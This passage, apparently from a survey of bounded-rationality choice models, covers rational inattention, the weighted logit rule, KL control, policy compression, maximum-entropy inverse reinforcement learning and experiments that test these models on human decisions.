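At a prior of 0.7, the agent takes action 1 about 93 percent of the time. In state 2, where action 2 is better, it takes action 2 only 16 percent of the time. Yet whichever action it takes is right with probability e/(1 + e), or 0.731. At every prior in the table at which the agent learns anything, it learns just enough to be 73 percent sure of its action. At a prior of 0.7, this raises its accuracy by 0.031 at an information cost of 0.029, so learning is barely worthwhile. Once the prior exceeds 0.731, the agent is already more than 73 percent sure that action 1 is right, so it learns nothing and always takes action 1.

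An agent with a fixed, even default would instead take action 2 in state 2 with probability 0.731, whatever the prior. The choices in the third row would also carry a much larger penalty for this agent, because their average divergence from an even default is 0.475 nats rather than 0.029.

An observer who ignores the weights can get the agent's preferences backwards. From the choices in state 2 alone, the logit rule with a uniform default implies that action 1 is worth 1.63 more than action 2, when it is worth 1 less. An observer could make the same mistake about the woman with the health plan. If she thinks it 75 percent likely that her old plan is still the better one, and the stakes and the price of attention are as in the example, she will renew every year without looking, even if she has no habit of renewing and no fondness for her insurer.

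Because the agent chooses its own signal, improving an action in the prior never makes the agent choose it less often. Matějka and McKay show that this can fail when the signal is fixed. Suppose two states are equally likely, action 1 pays −2 in the first and 4 in the second, and action 2 pays 0 in the first and −2 in the second. The agent sees the payoff of action 2 with noise of at most 1 in either direction, so it can tell the states apart and takes action 2 in the first state. If action 2's payoff in the second state rises to 0, the signal no longer distinguishes the states. Action 1 has the higher expected payoff, so the agent never takes action 2.

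### When options look alike beforehand

Suppose swapping the options' labels would leave the prior unchanged, so that nothing distinguishes them before the agent starts to learn. Each of the N options then has a weight of 1/N, the weights cancel, and the rule becomes the plain logit rule with β = 1/λ. The rest of the prior makes no difference, provided the options sometimes have different payoffs. McFadden's derivation requires random noise with one particular distribution, for which Matějka and McKay see no clear economic or psychological justification. They derive the logit form from the cost of information instead. An observer can therefore assume Boltzmann rationality more safely for a shopper facing ten unfamiliar brands than for one who has bought the same brand for years.

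The psychologist Duncan Luce had derived the logit rule in 1959 from an axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires that the odds of choosing x over y stay the same whatever else is on offer. Matějka and McKay replace it with two weaker axioms, which they illustrate with these prizes:

| State | Prize from action 1 | Prize from action 2 | Prize from action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
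| 1 | mug | mug | nothing |
| 2 | pen | pen | T-shirt |
| 3 | nothing | pen | T-shirt |

Actions 2 and 3 each lead to the same prize in state 3 as in state 2, so the first axiom requires the odds between them to be the same in both states. Actions 1 and 2 both lead to a mug in state 1 and both to a pen in state 2, so the second axiom requires the odds between them to be the same in those two states, whatever the shared prize is. Those odds need not be even, because the agent's prior may make it favour action 1. Luce's axiom, by contrast, would not let the odds of a pen over a T-shirt depend on which action delivers the pen. If the agent takes at least three of the actions with positive probability, the two axioms hold exactly when some set of weights and utilities reproduces its choices through the weighted logit rule. The axioms test the form of the rule, but not whether the weights are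 the best ones for the agent's prior.

### Red buses, blue buses and a new option

In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu raised an objection to Luce's axiom that later became famous as the red bus and blue bus problem. A traveller takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time. The company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. The logit rule now gives each of the three options a probability of a third, so it predicts that the traveller will take the train less often because of a difference in bus colour.

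A rationally inattentive traveller treats the two buses as one option. They have the same utility in every state, so only the sum of their weights enters Z(s), and the probability of taking the train stays at one half. Unlike in the free-energy model, the modeller doesn't have to divide default probability between the buses.

Buses that are similar but not identical fall in between. In Matějka and McKay's example, the train is always worth 1/2, while each bus is equally likely to be fast, and worth 1, or slow, and worth 0. If the buses are always equally fast, they count as one option and share a probability of one half. If one is fast exactly when the other is slow, the traveller never takes the train. With unrelated speeds and λ = 0.4, the train is the best choice 25 percent of the time, but the traveller takes it only about 15 percent of the time, because comparing the buses with each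 other is a better use of attention than checking whether both are slow. When the correlation between their speeds falls below about −0.31, the traveller stops taking the train, even though both buses may be slow as often as 17 percent of the time.

Adding an option can also make an existing one more popular. Matějka and McKay prove this with two states and three actions. Action 1 yields 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, action 2 yields 1/2 in both, and action 3 yields Y in state 1 and −Y in state 2. Take λ = 1 and a prior of 0.7 on state 1. With only the first two actions available, learning isn't worthwhile, so the agent always takes action 2. Adding action 3 with Y = 3 makes mistakes about the state more harmful, so the agent learns, and it takes action 1 when it finds that state 2 is likely. It no longer takes action 2 at all, and the overall probability of action 1 rises from zero to 30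 percent, reaching 96 percent in state 2.

No random-utility model can produce this. In such a model, each option has a randomly drawn utility and the person picks the option with the highest utility, so adding an option can't make any existing one more likely to be chosen.

### Options that never get considered

Marketing researchers have long held that shoppers choose from a small consideration set and ignore everything else. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, showed that the Shannon cost makes such sets optimal. They added that, for each action the agent never takes, the sum in the normalisation condition must be at most 1.

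Without this addition, many wrong answers pass the test. Always taking the same action, however bad, satisfies Theorem 1, because a weight of 1 on one action gives back a weight of 1. In the two-state example with a prior of 0.7, suppose the agent always takes action 1. The sum for action 2 is 0.7/e + 0.3e, or 1.07, so the agent should sometimes take action 2. With a prior of 0.75, the sum is 0.96, so never taking action 2 is optimal.

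Caplin and colleagues apply the condition to a shopper choosing among ten goods, one of which is worth 1 and the others nothing. The shopper's prior probability that a good is the valuable one starts at 22 percent for the first good and falls by a fifth with each subsequent good. At λ = 1 the shopper buys only from the first three goods, with probabilities of about 54, 32 and 14 percent, and ignores the other seven even though there is a 45 percent chance that the valuable one is among them. Whichever of the three the shopper buys, it is the valuable one about 31 percent of the time. The shopper therefore makes mistakes within the consideration set too, whereas most earlier models assumed that people choose perfectly from the options they consider.

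Making information easier to acquire, by lowering λ, doesn't always enlarge the set of options the agent uses. In another example from the same paper, a safe option pays 5.5 and five risky ones each pay 10 or 0 with equal probability, independently of one another. At λ = 30 the agent always takes the safe option, at λ = 20 it mixes safe and risky, and at λ = 2 it uses only the risky ones. At λ = 1 the safe option returns, because the agent takes it after discovering that all five risky options are bad. When λ is high, the agent takes the safe option to avoid learning much, and all five risky options are then bad only about 4 percent of the time, hardly more often than by chance.

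When the payoffs are in money, risk aversion pushes people towards the safe option much as the effort of learning about the options does. For example, someone who never buys shares may dislike risk, or may find companies tedious to study.

### Other prices for information

Under the Shannon cost, a state matters only through its payoffs. Suppose a person earns a prize for telling whether a screen shows more red dots than blue ones. In the model, a split of 51 to 49 is as easy to judge as one of 90 to 10, because the prize is the same. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017) prove in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* that only the Shannon cost has this feature within a broad family of cost functions. Their axiom, invariance under compression, requires that choices stay the same when a modeller merges or splits states without changing the probabilities of the payoffs, but people in experiments violate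 it.

The broader family consists of posterior-separable costs. A signal leads the agent to one of several posterior beliefs, and the cost is the average of some strictly convex function T over these beliefs, minus its value at the prior:

cost = Σ Pr(posterior) T(posterior) − T(prior)

If T is minus λ times the entropy, the result is the Shannon cost. *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (2022) notes that this cost is also proportional to the expected KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. Suppose two states are equally likely, and a signal moves the probability of the first to 0.8 with probability 1/4 and to 0.4 with probability 3/4. The Shannon cost is then 0.063λ. If T used the sum of squared probabilities instead of minus the entropy, the cost would be 0.06λ.

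These two numbers are close, but the two costs lead to different behaviour. Under the Shannon cost, an agent never rules out a state completely, because the marginal cost of reducing doubt grows without limit as the doubt approaches zero. Under the cost based on squares, an agent facing the even version of the two-state example would learn the state for certain once λ fell to 0.5.

Caplin and colleagues call the cost uniformly posterior-separable if the same function T applies for every prior. In the version published in 2022, they split the behavioural test into two axioms. Locally Invariant Posteriors identifies the uniformly posterior-separable costs, and Only Payoffs Matter identifies the costs for which learning depends only on uncertainty about payoffs. Only the Shannon cost satisfies both axioms.

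A convex T also guarantees that a more informative signal never costs less. One signal is more informative than another, in David Blackwell's standard sense, if adding noise to the first can produce the second. Cheng and Kim (2024), in *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, treat respecting this order as the most basic requirement on any measure of information, and confirm that a posterior-separable cost meets it if and only if T is convex.

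Convexity permits many different cost functions. Bloedel and colleagues let the modeller group similar states into nests, so that the agent first learns which nest contains the true state and then pays separately to distinguish the states within it. *The Cost of Information* (2018) instead takes as an axiom that the cost of two independent experiments is the sum of their separate costs. The Shannon cost violates this axiom. If a test is right 80 percent of the time and the prior is even, one test provides 0.193 nats and two independent tests provide 0.319, so the second costs about a third less than the first. This is odd if the cost represents a laboratory's fee or an hour of reading, but less odd if it represents the effort of changing one's mind.

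### The equivalence with random utility

Additive random-utility models, which economists use to study demand, generalise McFadden's derivation of the logit rule. Each option's utility is the sum of a systematic part v and a random part. The person knows this utility exactly, but the researcher can't see the random part. Different distributions of the random part lead to different models, including logit, probit and nested logit. In nested logit, some options are closer substitutes than others.

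Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, proved that for a given prior, and under mild conditions on the noise, every model of this kind is equivalent to one with costly information. They replace the entropy −Σ p(a) ln p(a) in the Shannon cost with −Σ p(a) ln Sₐ(p), where the functions Sₐ come from the distribution of the noise. For logit, Sₐ(p) is p(a), which recovers the Shannon cost.

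They first calculate the random-utility choice probabilities for each set of systematic utilities v, then average them over the prior to get the overall probabilities p, and finally subtract ln Sₐ(p) from the utility of each option. An inattentive agent with these shifted utilities and this cost chooses every option with the same probability, in every state, as the person with random utility. The construction also works in reverse, from an inattentive agent to a person with random utility, if any option that the agent never considers is given a systematic utility of minus infinity.

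In a nested example, five options have values drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, with three options in one nest and two in the other. With a nesting parameter of 0.5, the agent picks each option in the larger nest 22 percent of the time and each one in the smaller nest 17 percent, although all five are equally promising. It picks the best option 35.5 percent of the time, compared with 28.3 percent under the Shannon cost. Fosgerau and colleagues interpret the nested cost as letting information spill over between similar options, as when a shopper learns something about all the vegetables in a shop by looking at one. But part of the improvement has a simpler explanation, which is that this parameter halves the cost of information that only separates options within a nest, so the same behaviour never costs more than under the Shannon cost and usually costs less.

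That discount also makes the inattentive reading doubtful. A fact that tells a traveller which of two options to take costs half as much to learn when the options are in the same nest as when they are in different nests, although the information is identical. Bloedel and colleagues object that costs of this type need not rise with informativeness, and that the model therefore can't generally describe someone acquiring information. The equivalence holds mathematically, but it doesn't show that attention plausibly explains every random-utility model. The objection doesn't apply to logit, where the cost is mutual information.

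Even in the logit case, an observer can't always tell preferences from mistakes. In the two-state example with a prior of 0.7, the agent's choices fit a logit random-utility model in which the systematic utility of action 1 exceeds that of action 2 by 3.63 in state 1 and by 1.63 in state 2. They fit rational inattention equally well, with differences of 1 and −1 and a shift of 2.63 from the weights. Under random utility, the agent usually prefers action 1 in state 2 and is right to take it, whereas under rational inattention it makes a mistake 84 percent of the time in that state and would benefit from better information. More observations under the same prior and menu would not show which model is correct. Both processes may also operate in the same data. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (Kristensen and Zhu, 2026) combines them in one model, in which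 people differ in ways the researcher can't see and also learn imperfectly. Full information is the special case where λ is zero.

The two accounts make different predictions when the prior or the menu changes. If the prior on state 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and the payoffs stay the same, the inattentive agent's probability of taking action 2 in state 2 falls from 0.731 to 0.164. A person with random utility already knows what the actions are worth, so her probability stays at 0.731. To tell the accounts apart this way, the observer still has to know that beliefs changed while tastes stayed the same.

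## Choices that unfold over time

The woman with the health plan chooses more than once. When next year's prices come out, she will still have the plan she picks this year, and she may renew it out of habit. To infer what she wants, an observer needs a model in which each choice changes the situation she faces in later ones.

The usual model is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability T(s'|s,a) of moving to each next state s'. The next state depends on the present state and action but on nothing earlier. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, and the agent's policy gives the probability p(a|s) of each action in each state. A perfect maximiser can find the best policy from an equation that Richard Bellman published in the 1950s:

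V(s) = max Q(s,a), where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s')

The maximum is taken over actions and the sum over next states. V(s) is the value of being in state s, and Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and choosing optimally afterwards.

### Softening the maximum

A free-energy agent has a default p0(a|s) in every state and pays 1/β for each nat by which it departs from that default. At the last step it faces an ordinary one-off choice, which is worth the certainty equivalent (1/β) ln Z. One step earlier, it can add that value to the reward of any action that leads there, and the earlier choice becomes a one-off problem too, with Q in place of U. Repeating this back to the start gives

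V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ p0(a|s) exp(βQ(s,a))

p(a|s) = p0(a|s) exp(β[Q(s,a) − V(s)])

The first line is Bellman's equation with the maximum replaced by a log-sum-exp weighted by the default. The second is a logit policy for each step.

Suppose that the new plan is worth 1 more per year than the old one, that β is 1, and that the woman doesn't discount the future. Her habit gives a default probability of 0.9 to whichever plan she holds. If she still has the old plan in the last year, she switches with probability 0.23. With two years left, the probability is 0.40, and with three it is 0.52, because switching early also makes her habit favour the better plan. An observer who treated her choice with two years left as a one-off would estimate the new plan's yearly advantage at 1.78 instead of 1.

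In this calculation she foresees her own limits. She could instead apply the logit rule to Bellman's original Q, which assumes she will choose perfectly from next year on. She would then expect to switch next year anyway, so switching now would gain her only one year of the better plan, and the probability that she switches with two years left would fall from 0.40 to 0.23. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Ramachandran and Amir used Bellman's original values in an early Bayesian method for inferring rewards. The method therefore treats randomness in choice as an error that the agent doesn't plan for.

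### Three information measures

Models of sequential choice also use the mutual information between states and actions, and the entropy of trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions. Both are easy to confuse with the KL divergence from a fixed default. Suppose a driver meets two kinds of junction, equally often and in random order. The left turn is quicker at one kind and the right turn at the other. The table gives each measure in nats per junction.

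| Driver's policy | KL divergence from an even default | Mutual information | Trajectory entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always turn left | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Toss a coin | 0 | 0 | 1.386 |
| Always take the quicker turn | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Always turning left departs from the even default as much as always taking the quicker turn, but only the second requires the driver to tell the junctions apart. Trajectory entropy enters a model as a reward, not a penalty. In every row, 0.693 nats of it come from the random order of the junctions, which the driver doesn't control.

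### KL control

Emanuel Todorov used the KL divergence from a fixed default to make control problems easier to solve. In his linearly solvable control, the agent directly picks the probabilities u(x'|x) of moving from state x to each state x', instead of picking actions. The default is the passive dynamics p(x'|x), which describe how the system moves if nobody intervenes. At each step the agent incurs a cost q(x) for its state plus the KL divergence of u from p. Without the KL cost, according to *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012), the agent would jump to the state with the lowest cost.

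If v(x) is the lowest total cost from x onwards, its exponential z(x) = exp(−v(x)) is the desirability of x. With a price of 1 per nat and no discounting, the recursion becomes

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x'|x) z(x')

This equation is linear in z, so the agent can solve it as a set of simultaneous equations. To find the best policy, the agent multiplies each passive probability by the desirability of the next state and rescales the results so they add up to one.

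A boat drifts along four places in a row, moving one place left or right with equal probability. Rocks at the left end carry a penalty of 3, and a harbour at the right end carries none. The desirability of each middle place is the average of its neighbours', so the four values rise in equal steps: 0.05, 0.37, 0.68 and 1. Next to the rocks, the best policy moves the boat right with probability 0.93. From there, the boat reaches the harbour 91 percent of the time under this policy, compared with 33 percent if it drifts.

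In KL control, the KL divergence can represent physical effort. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) links departures from the environment's passive dynamics to the energy they require. Ortega and colleagues contrast KL control, where the randomness comes from these passive dynamics, with their own model, where behaviour is random because the agent's capacity for information is limited.

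Researchers on animal behaviour use both interpretations of the divergence. *Value-complexity tradeoff explains mouse navigational learning* compares a mouse's movements with those of a naive animal that doesn't know where the platform is, and treats the divergence between them as the information needed to select actions. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* treats the divergence as resistance from the passive dynamics and subtracts it from the reward.

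### Policy compression

According to Ortega and Lee, Naftali Tishby and Daniel Polani asked which policy is simplest for a given expected utility. Rubin, Shamir and Tishby developed this trade-off between simplicity and expected utility for Markov decision processes, and Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman later called it policy compression. The agent maximises its expected reward minus 1/β times the mutual information between states and actions. For a single step, the solution is the weighted logit rule of rational inattention, in which each action's weight p(a) is the agent's average probability of taking it.

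This agent may see the state perfectly, unlike a rationally inattentive one. Its objective instead penalizes making its action depend on the state, which can represent the effort of remembering a different response for each situation. In the earlier two-state example with a prior of 0.7, the agent takes action 2 only 16 percent of the time in state 2, even when it knows the state.

Experimenters can test for this dependence on the prior by varying how often each state appears. When choices span several steps, the model is harder to solve than one with a fixed default, because the average p(a) depends on how often the agent visits each state, which depends on its policy, which in turn depends on p(a). A modeller can start with a guess for p(a), solve the recursion, recompute the average and repeat.

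The amount of mutual information also depends on how the modeller labels the actions. For example, suppose a group of customers always keep their present plan, and half are on an old plan and half on a new one. Their choices carry 0.693 nats of information about their present plan if the actions are labelled "old plan" and "new plan", but none if they are labelled "keep" and "switch". A modeller who wants to measure the complexity of a habit therefore has to decide first which choices count as the same action.

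Models of rational inattention need further additions to cover choices over time, because what an agent learns today can still be useful tomorrow. Rawat and Rust note that Matějka and McKay's model covers a single round of learning. To extend it, a modeller would have to include the agent's current beliefs in the state and update them after each observation.

### Maximum entropy and the gamble

Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced the maximum-entropy model in 2008 as a method for inferring rewards, not as a theory of limited thinking. Suppose an observer records features of a driver's trips, such as distance and number of turns, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Many sets of weights may lead to policies with the driver's average totals. As Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the principle of maximum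 entropy settles the choice by selecting the most uncertain distribution that matches those totals. If every action has one certain outcome, this gives a logit rule over complete trajectories:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(total reward)

The scale of the reward absorbs β. Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to taxi routes in Pittsburgh, where the result of each turn a driver makes is fairly certain.

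Rewarding entropy and penalising departures from an even default can predict different behaviour, even in a predictable world. Suppose three routes are equally quick. A left turn leads to one, and a right turn leads to a second junction where the driver chooses between the other two. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of a third, so the driver turns right two times out of three. With an even default at each junction, a free-energy agent turns right half the time and takes each of the two routes beyond with probability a quarter. The two models give the same probabilities if every step offers the same number of actions, because the entropy and the divergence then add up to a constant.

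A more serious problem appears when outcomes are random. Suppose a person can choose between a safe payoff of 0 and an even gamble on +2 or −2, with β = 1. Gleave and Toyer warn against extending the model by multiplying the exponential of each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability. This would give the safe trajectory a weight of 1, winning a weight of ½e², or 3.69, and losing a weight of ½e⁻², or 0.07. The model would then predict that the person gambles with probability 3.76/4.76, or 79 percent, although the gamble is worth no more on average than the safe payoff. It would also predict that people who gamble win 98 percent of the time, as though they could choose the outcome.

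Rejection sampling shows how an agent could behave like this. Suppose the agent imagines a complete future, including the toss of the coin, and accepts that future with a probability that rises exponentially with its payoff. It will often accept the gamble because it happened to imagine winning. To value the gamble correctly, it has to average over many imagined tosses before deciding.

The error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of a net gain of 20 and otherwise loses 1. Its expected payoff is almost exactly −1, but the trajectory model predicts that a person with β = 1 will choose it over a guaranteed payoff of 0 99.8 percent of the time. A logit rule based on the expected payoff predicts 27 percent.

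Ziebart and colleagues repaired the model in 2010 by maximising causal entropy instead:

H = E[−Σ γᵗ ln p(aₜ|sₜ)]

where the sum runs over time steps t. "Causal" means that each action can depend on the past but not on future states. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of a trajectory is the sum of this quantity and the entropy of the world's own transitions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the transition part "bonus entropy", since it rewards a policy for heading wherever the world is most unpredictable. In the gamble, the bonus alone would raise the predicted probability to 67 percent, even if the model kept the coin fair. Causal entropy leaves the bonus out. The gamble's Q is then ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0, the same as the safe payoff, and the model predicts 50 percent. If every action has one certain outcome, the bonus is zero and the causal and trajectory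 versions are identical, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) confirms.

An observer who uses the wrong version will also misread preferences. If someone gambles half the time, the causal model implies that she is indifferent. The trajectory model implies that she dislikes gambling enough to give up 1.32 to avoid it, because without that dislike it would predict that she gambles 79 percent of the time.

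To fit the causal model, an observer guesses the reward weights, solves the recursion for the policy, and compares the policy's average feature totals with the person's. The observer then raises the weight of any feature that the policy produces too little of, lowers the others, and repeats until the totals match. Gleave and Toyer show that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, matching the totals is the same as finding the weights that make the observed choices most probable. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the method to large populations of interacting agents.

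### A separate β for each node

Some people do like to gamble, and a model should be able to describe them. Ortega and colleagues represent a problem as a tree whose nodes include the agent's choices and chance events. Each node has its own inverse temperature β, and the node's value is the certainty equivalent of its branches at that β. At the agent's own nodes, β describes how well the agent chooses, and at chance nodes it describes how optimistic the agent is. For the same gamble, with β = 1 at the agent's own node, the model predicts the following.

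| β at the chance node | Value of the gamble | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | −2 | 12% |
| −1 | −1.32 | 21% |
| near 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.32 | 79% |
| +∞ | 2 | 88% |

The trajectory model's 79 percent corresponds to β = 1 at both nodes. That figure could therefore correctly describe someone who expects to be lucky, but using the model means assuming that everyone does. The causal model corresponds to a β near zero at the chance node. An agent with a very high β at its own nodes and a very negative β at chance nodes prepares for the worst case, like a chess player who assumes that the opponent will find the best reply.

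A modeller can also set β differently at different nodes to separate an attitude to risk from distrust of a model. In the tree for Ellsberg's experiment, Ortega and colleagues put the negative β on the node that determines the mixture of balls in the hidden box, which makes the visible box the better bet. If β is instead −1 for the draw of the ball and near 0 for the mixture, the hidden box is worth 0.42 and the visible one 0.38, so the person should prefer the hidden box. This is because pessimism about the draw makes the greatest difference when the two colours are equally likely, as in the visible box, while the hidden box may contain mostly one colour. Most people's preference for the visible box therefore fits distrust of the mixture rather than a general dislike of chance.

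This flexibility makes the inverse problem harder. Ortega and colleagues prove that a modeller can change the β at any node to any other nonzero value and keep the same behaviour by adjusting the rewards to compensate. For example, an optimist with β = 1 values a gamble between +2 and −2 at 1.32. A pessimist with β = −1 gives the gamble the same value if 0.65 replaces the +2 and 4.65 replaces the −2. An observer therefore has to know something about the rewards already to learn a person's attitude to chance from their choices.

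### Dynamic logit models

Economists reached the same recursion from a different starting point. In the 1980s John Rust extended McFadden's random-utility model to sequences of choices, an approach that economists call dynamic discrete choice. As in the one-off model, the person takes the best action given a random part of utility that the researcher can't see. Here it is a shock ε(a) to the reward at each step, such as a temporary inconvenience. If the shocks are independent draws from an extreme-value distribution with mean zero and scale σ, the researcher sees a logit policy with

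V(s) = σ ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ)

With σ = 1/β, this is the recursion of the maximum-causal-entropy model. Rawat and Rust explain why it contains an entropy term although nobody in the model wants to be unpredictable. When a person chooses an action that has probability p(a|s), that action's shock averages −σ ln p(a|s). The average is 0.69σ for an action she takes half the time and 4.6σ for one she takes once in a hundred times, because only a large shock could have made her choose the rarer action. Averaged over the actions she chooses, the shock equals σ times the entropy of the policy.

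The shared formula therefore means something different in each model. In the free-energy model, the person chooses at random because deliberation takes effort, and some of her choices are mistakes. In the maximum-entropy model, the randomness reflects the observer's decision to assume no more than the data support. In Rust's model, the person makes no mistakes. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people would care about the entropy of their own policy, and prefer the account based on shocks. Their objection applies to models in which people value randomness itself, but not to the free-energy model, where the information term represents the effort of choosing.

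These interpretations also differ on the value of keeping options open. In Rust's model, the driver who turns right in the three-route example can take whichever of the two remaining routes suits her better when she gets there. Closing one of them would lower her expected utility by 0.69σ. A free-energy agent with an even default would lose nothing, because the routes are equally good and it would shift its whole default to the remaining one. A transport planner deciding whether a spare route is worth maintaining needs to know which account is right.

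Economists mostly estimate such models to predict the effects of untried policies. Rawat and Rust cite work on Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been among the highest in the world and have varied too little to estimate their effects by simply comparing past years. Gillingham and colleagues estimated consumers' preferences from their decisions to own and trade cars, then computed how consumers would behave under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Such predictions depend on recovering the rewards, but different rewards can produce the same sequential behaviour.

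The standard model also assumes that, given the observed state, this year's shocks don't help predict next year's. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say it is made to keep computation manageable. It fits a customer who renews because she is busy this month, but not one who renews because she has liked the same doctor for ten years, unless the researcher can observe that attachment and include it in the state. Otherwise the researcher may attribute her repeated renewals to the difficulty of switching.

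## How well the models describe people

Someone who observes the woman's renewals knows neither what she wants nor what limits her. An experimenter can decide which answers earn money, and can vary the time, the stakes or how often each situation comes up. If participants want to give the answers that earn money, their departures from the best choice come from their limits, and the experimenter can check whether these departures have the form a model predicts. Most tests of information-theoretic models work this way.

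### Deliberation under time limits

Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, tested the free-energy model on 30 people recruited online. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles around a central pattern of three. Participants set the colours of the central circles so that at least one of them matched each patch in both colour and position. Only one of the eight possible settings was right. Participants practised four puzzles for ten seconds at a time. In the test they had 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds and did not know beforehand which.

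For each participant, Ortega and Stocker fitted one β per time limit and one utility for each answer to each puzzle. They took the default from the participant's overall answer frequencies. Each doubling of the time added roughly the same amount to β. With less time, people's answers were closer to their default, which favoured the solution to the most frequent puzzle and the all-black and all-white settings. The KL divergence between the observed choices and the model's predictions averaged 0.035 bits, compared with 0.050 for the logit rule with a uniform default.

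This comparison works only because there were several time limits. With a single limit, adjusting the utilities could reproduce the effect of the default, and the two rules would fit equally well. No one set of utilities can do this across several limits, because the default keeps the same weight while β changes. The small errors are less impressive. Apart from the default, the model has 37 free parameters per participant to fit 105 independent choice frequencies, and Ortega and Stocker measured the errors on the same data they used for fitting.

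The fitted utilities are also hard to read as preferences. On the four practised puzzles, the right answer had the highest utility, but on a fifth, which appeared only in the test, the answers had comparatively similar utilities. Solving the fifth puzzle counted as much as solving the others, so the difference reflects skill rather than desire. An observer who read the utilities as preferences would conclude that people hardly cared about solving it. The method may also explain some of the similarity. Each participant saw the fifth puzzle only 15 times, and Ortega and Stocker added one to every answer's count at each time limit, which makes such sparse data look more even.

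The model also applies to decisions that take a fifth of a second. Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, asked ten people to move a robotic handle to one of four partly overlapping targets. The movement always lasted 300 milliseconds. In some blocks participants had to start moving within 300 milliseconds of seeing the target, and in others within a stricter personal limit of about 200. A hit was worth 1 and a miss 0. The study used the mutual information between target and endpoint to measure how much planning had achieved. Under the stricter limit, the average reaction time fell from 202 to 154 milliseconds, the information fell from 1.56 to 1.42 bits, and people hit the target less often.

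Schach and colleagues compared each person's hit rate with the best rate possible for someone with the same amount of information and an equally unsteady hand. They measured unsteadiness in separate trials with a single target. On a scale where 0 is the best possible result without any information and 1 is this optimum, all ten participants averaged above 0.9. A high score means that people made good use of the information they had, not that they planned for the right length of time. Someone who planned very little could score just as well.

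In other blocks, one of the outer targets came up more often than the rest. According to the model, people can then keep the same hit rate with less information, and they roughly did. The information fell to 1.09 bits under the looser limit and 1.01 under the stricter one, while the hit rate did not change significantly. Movements to frequent targets were more precise than movements to rare ones, so people had changed how they moved. But they were less efficient than with equally likely targets, perhaps because they had not fully adapted. The estimates of β were too imprecise to show whether people had kept their β or their hit rate constant, which a modeller has to know to predict behaviour in a new situation.

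### Habits and reaction times

Policy compression makes a more distinctive prediction, because an agent that pays for mutual information favours whatever it does most often, even where that is wrong. Psychologists call such repetition perseveration. Suppose there are three pictures, each with one right key worth 1. The first picture appears 60 percent of the time and the others 20 percent each. At β = 2, the weights of the three keys are 0.73, 0.14 and 0.14, and these are the probabilities when the second picture appears:

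| Rule | First key (wrong) | Second key (right) | Third key (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with uniform default | 11% | 79% | 11% |
| Policy compression | 39% | 54% | 7% |

Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, looked for this asymmetry among wrong answers. They asked 200 people online to learn which of three keys went with each of three pictures. In the first task, one picture appeared three times as often as each of the others. When shown a rarer picture, participants pressed the common picture's key more than the other wrong key, though both were equally unrewarding. The effects were small, at 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations for the two rarer pictures. In the second task, one key was right for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second right key. For those two pictures, participants preferred the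 shared key to the second right key by 0.31 and 0.34 standard deviations.

The third task cut the time for an answer from two seconds to one, and mutual information and reward both fell. People pressed the most frequent key more often where it was wrong, but the rate of the other errors that Lai and Gershman examined did not change significantly. This pattern is better evidence for the model than a general drop in accuracy, which any account of time pressure would predict. Lai and Gershman also tested two rival learning models, one with a separate working memory, and neither could reproduce these biases.

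Reaction times also fit the model, but they are weaker evidence for it. In the 1950s the psychologist W. E. Hick found that the time people need to respond rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of options. Lai and Gershman explain such results by supposing that the brain reads a coded description of the situation at a constant number of bits per second, so policies with more mutual information take longer to carry out. Across participants, the correlation between mutual information and reaction time was between 0.51 and 0.67 in all six conditions, whereas the two rival models predicted a negative correlation. But people who take more care will answer both more slowly and more accurately, so the correlation could arise even if the brain doesn't work this way. Schach and colleagues add that time and information should be proportional only in special cases, such as a search that halves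 the possibilities at every step.

Most of Lai and Gershman's participants earned less than the best reward possible at their level of mutual information, so a penalty on mutual information explains only some of their errors. In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, people chose from a larger set of actions, including a safe one that would have earned them 0.2 per trial on average if they had always taken it. Most participants came fairly close to the best trade-off, but 13 earned 0.15 or less. No positive penalty on mutual information can explain these 13, because always taking the safe action would have earned them more with no mutual information.

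### Stakes and accuracy

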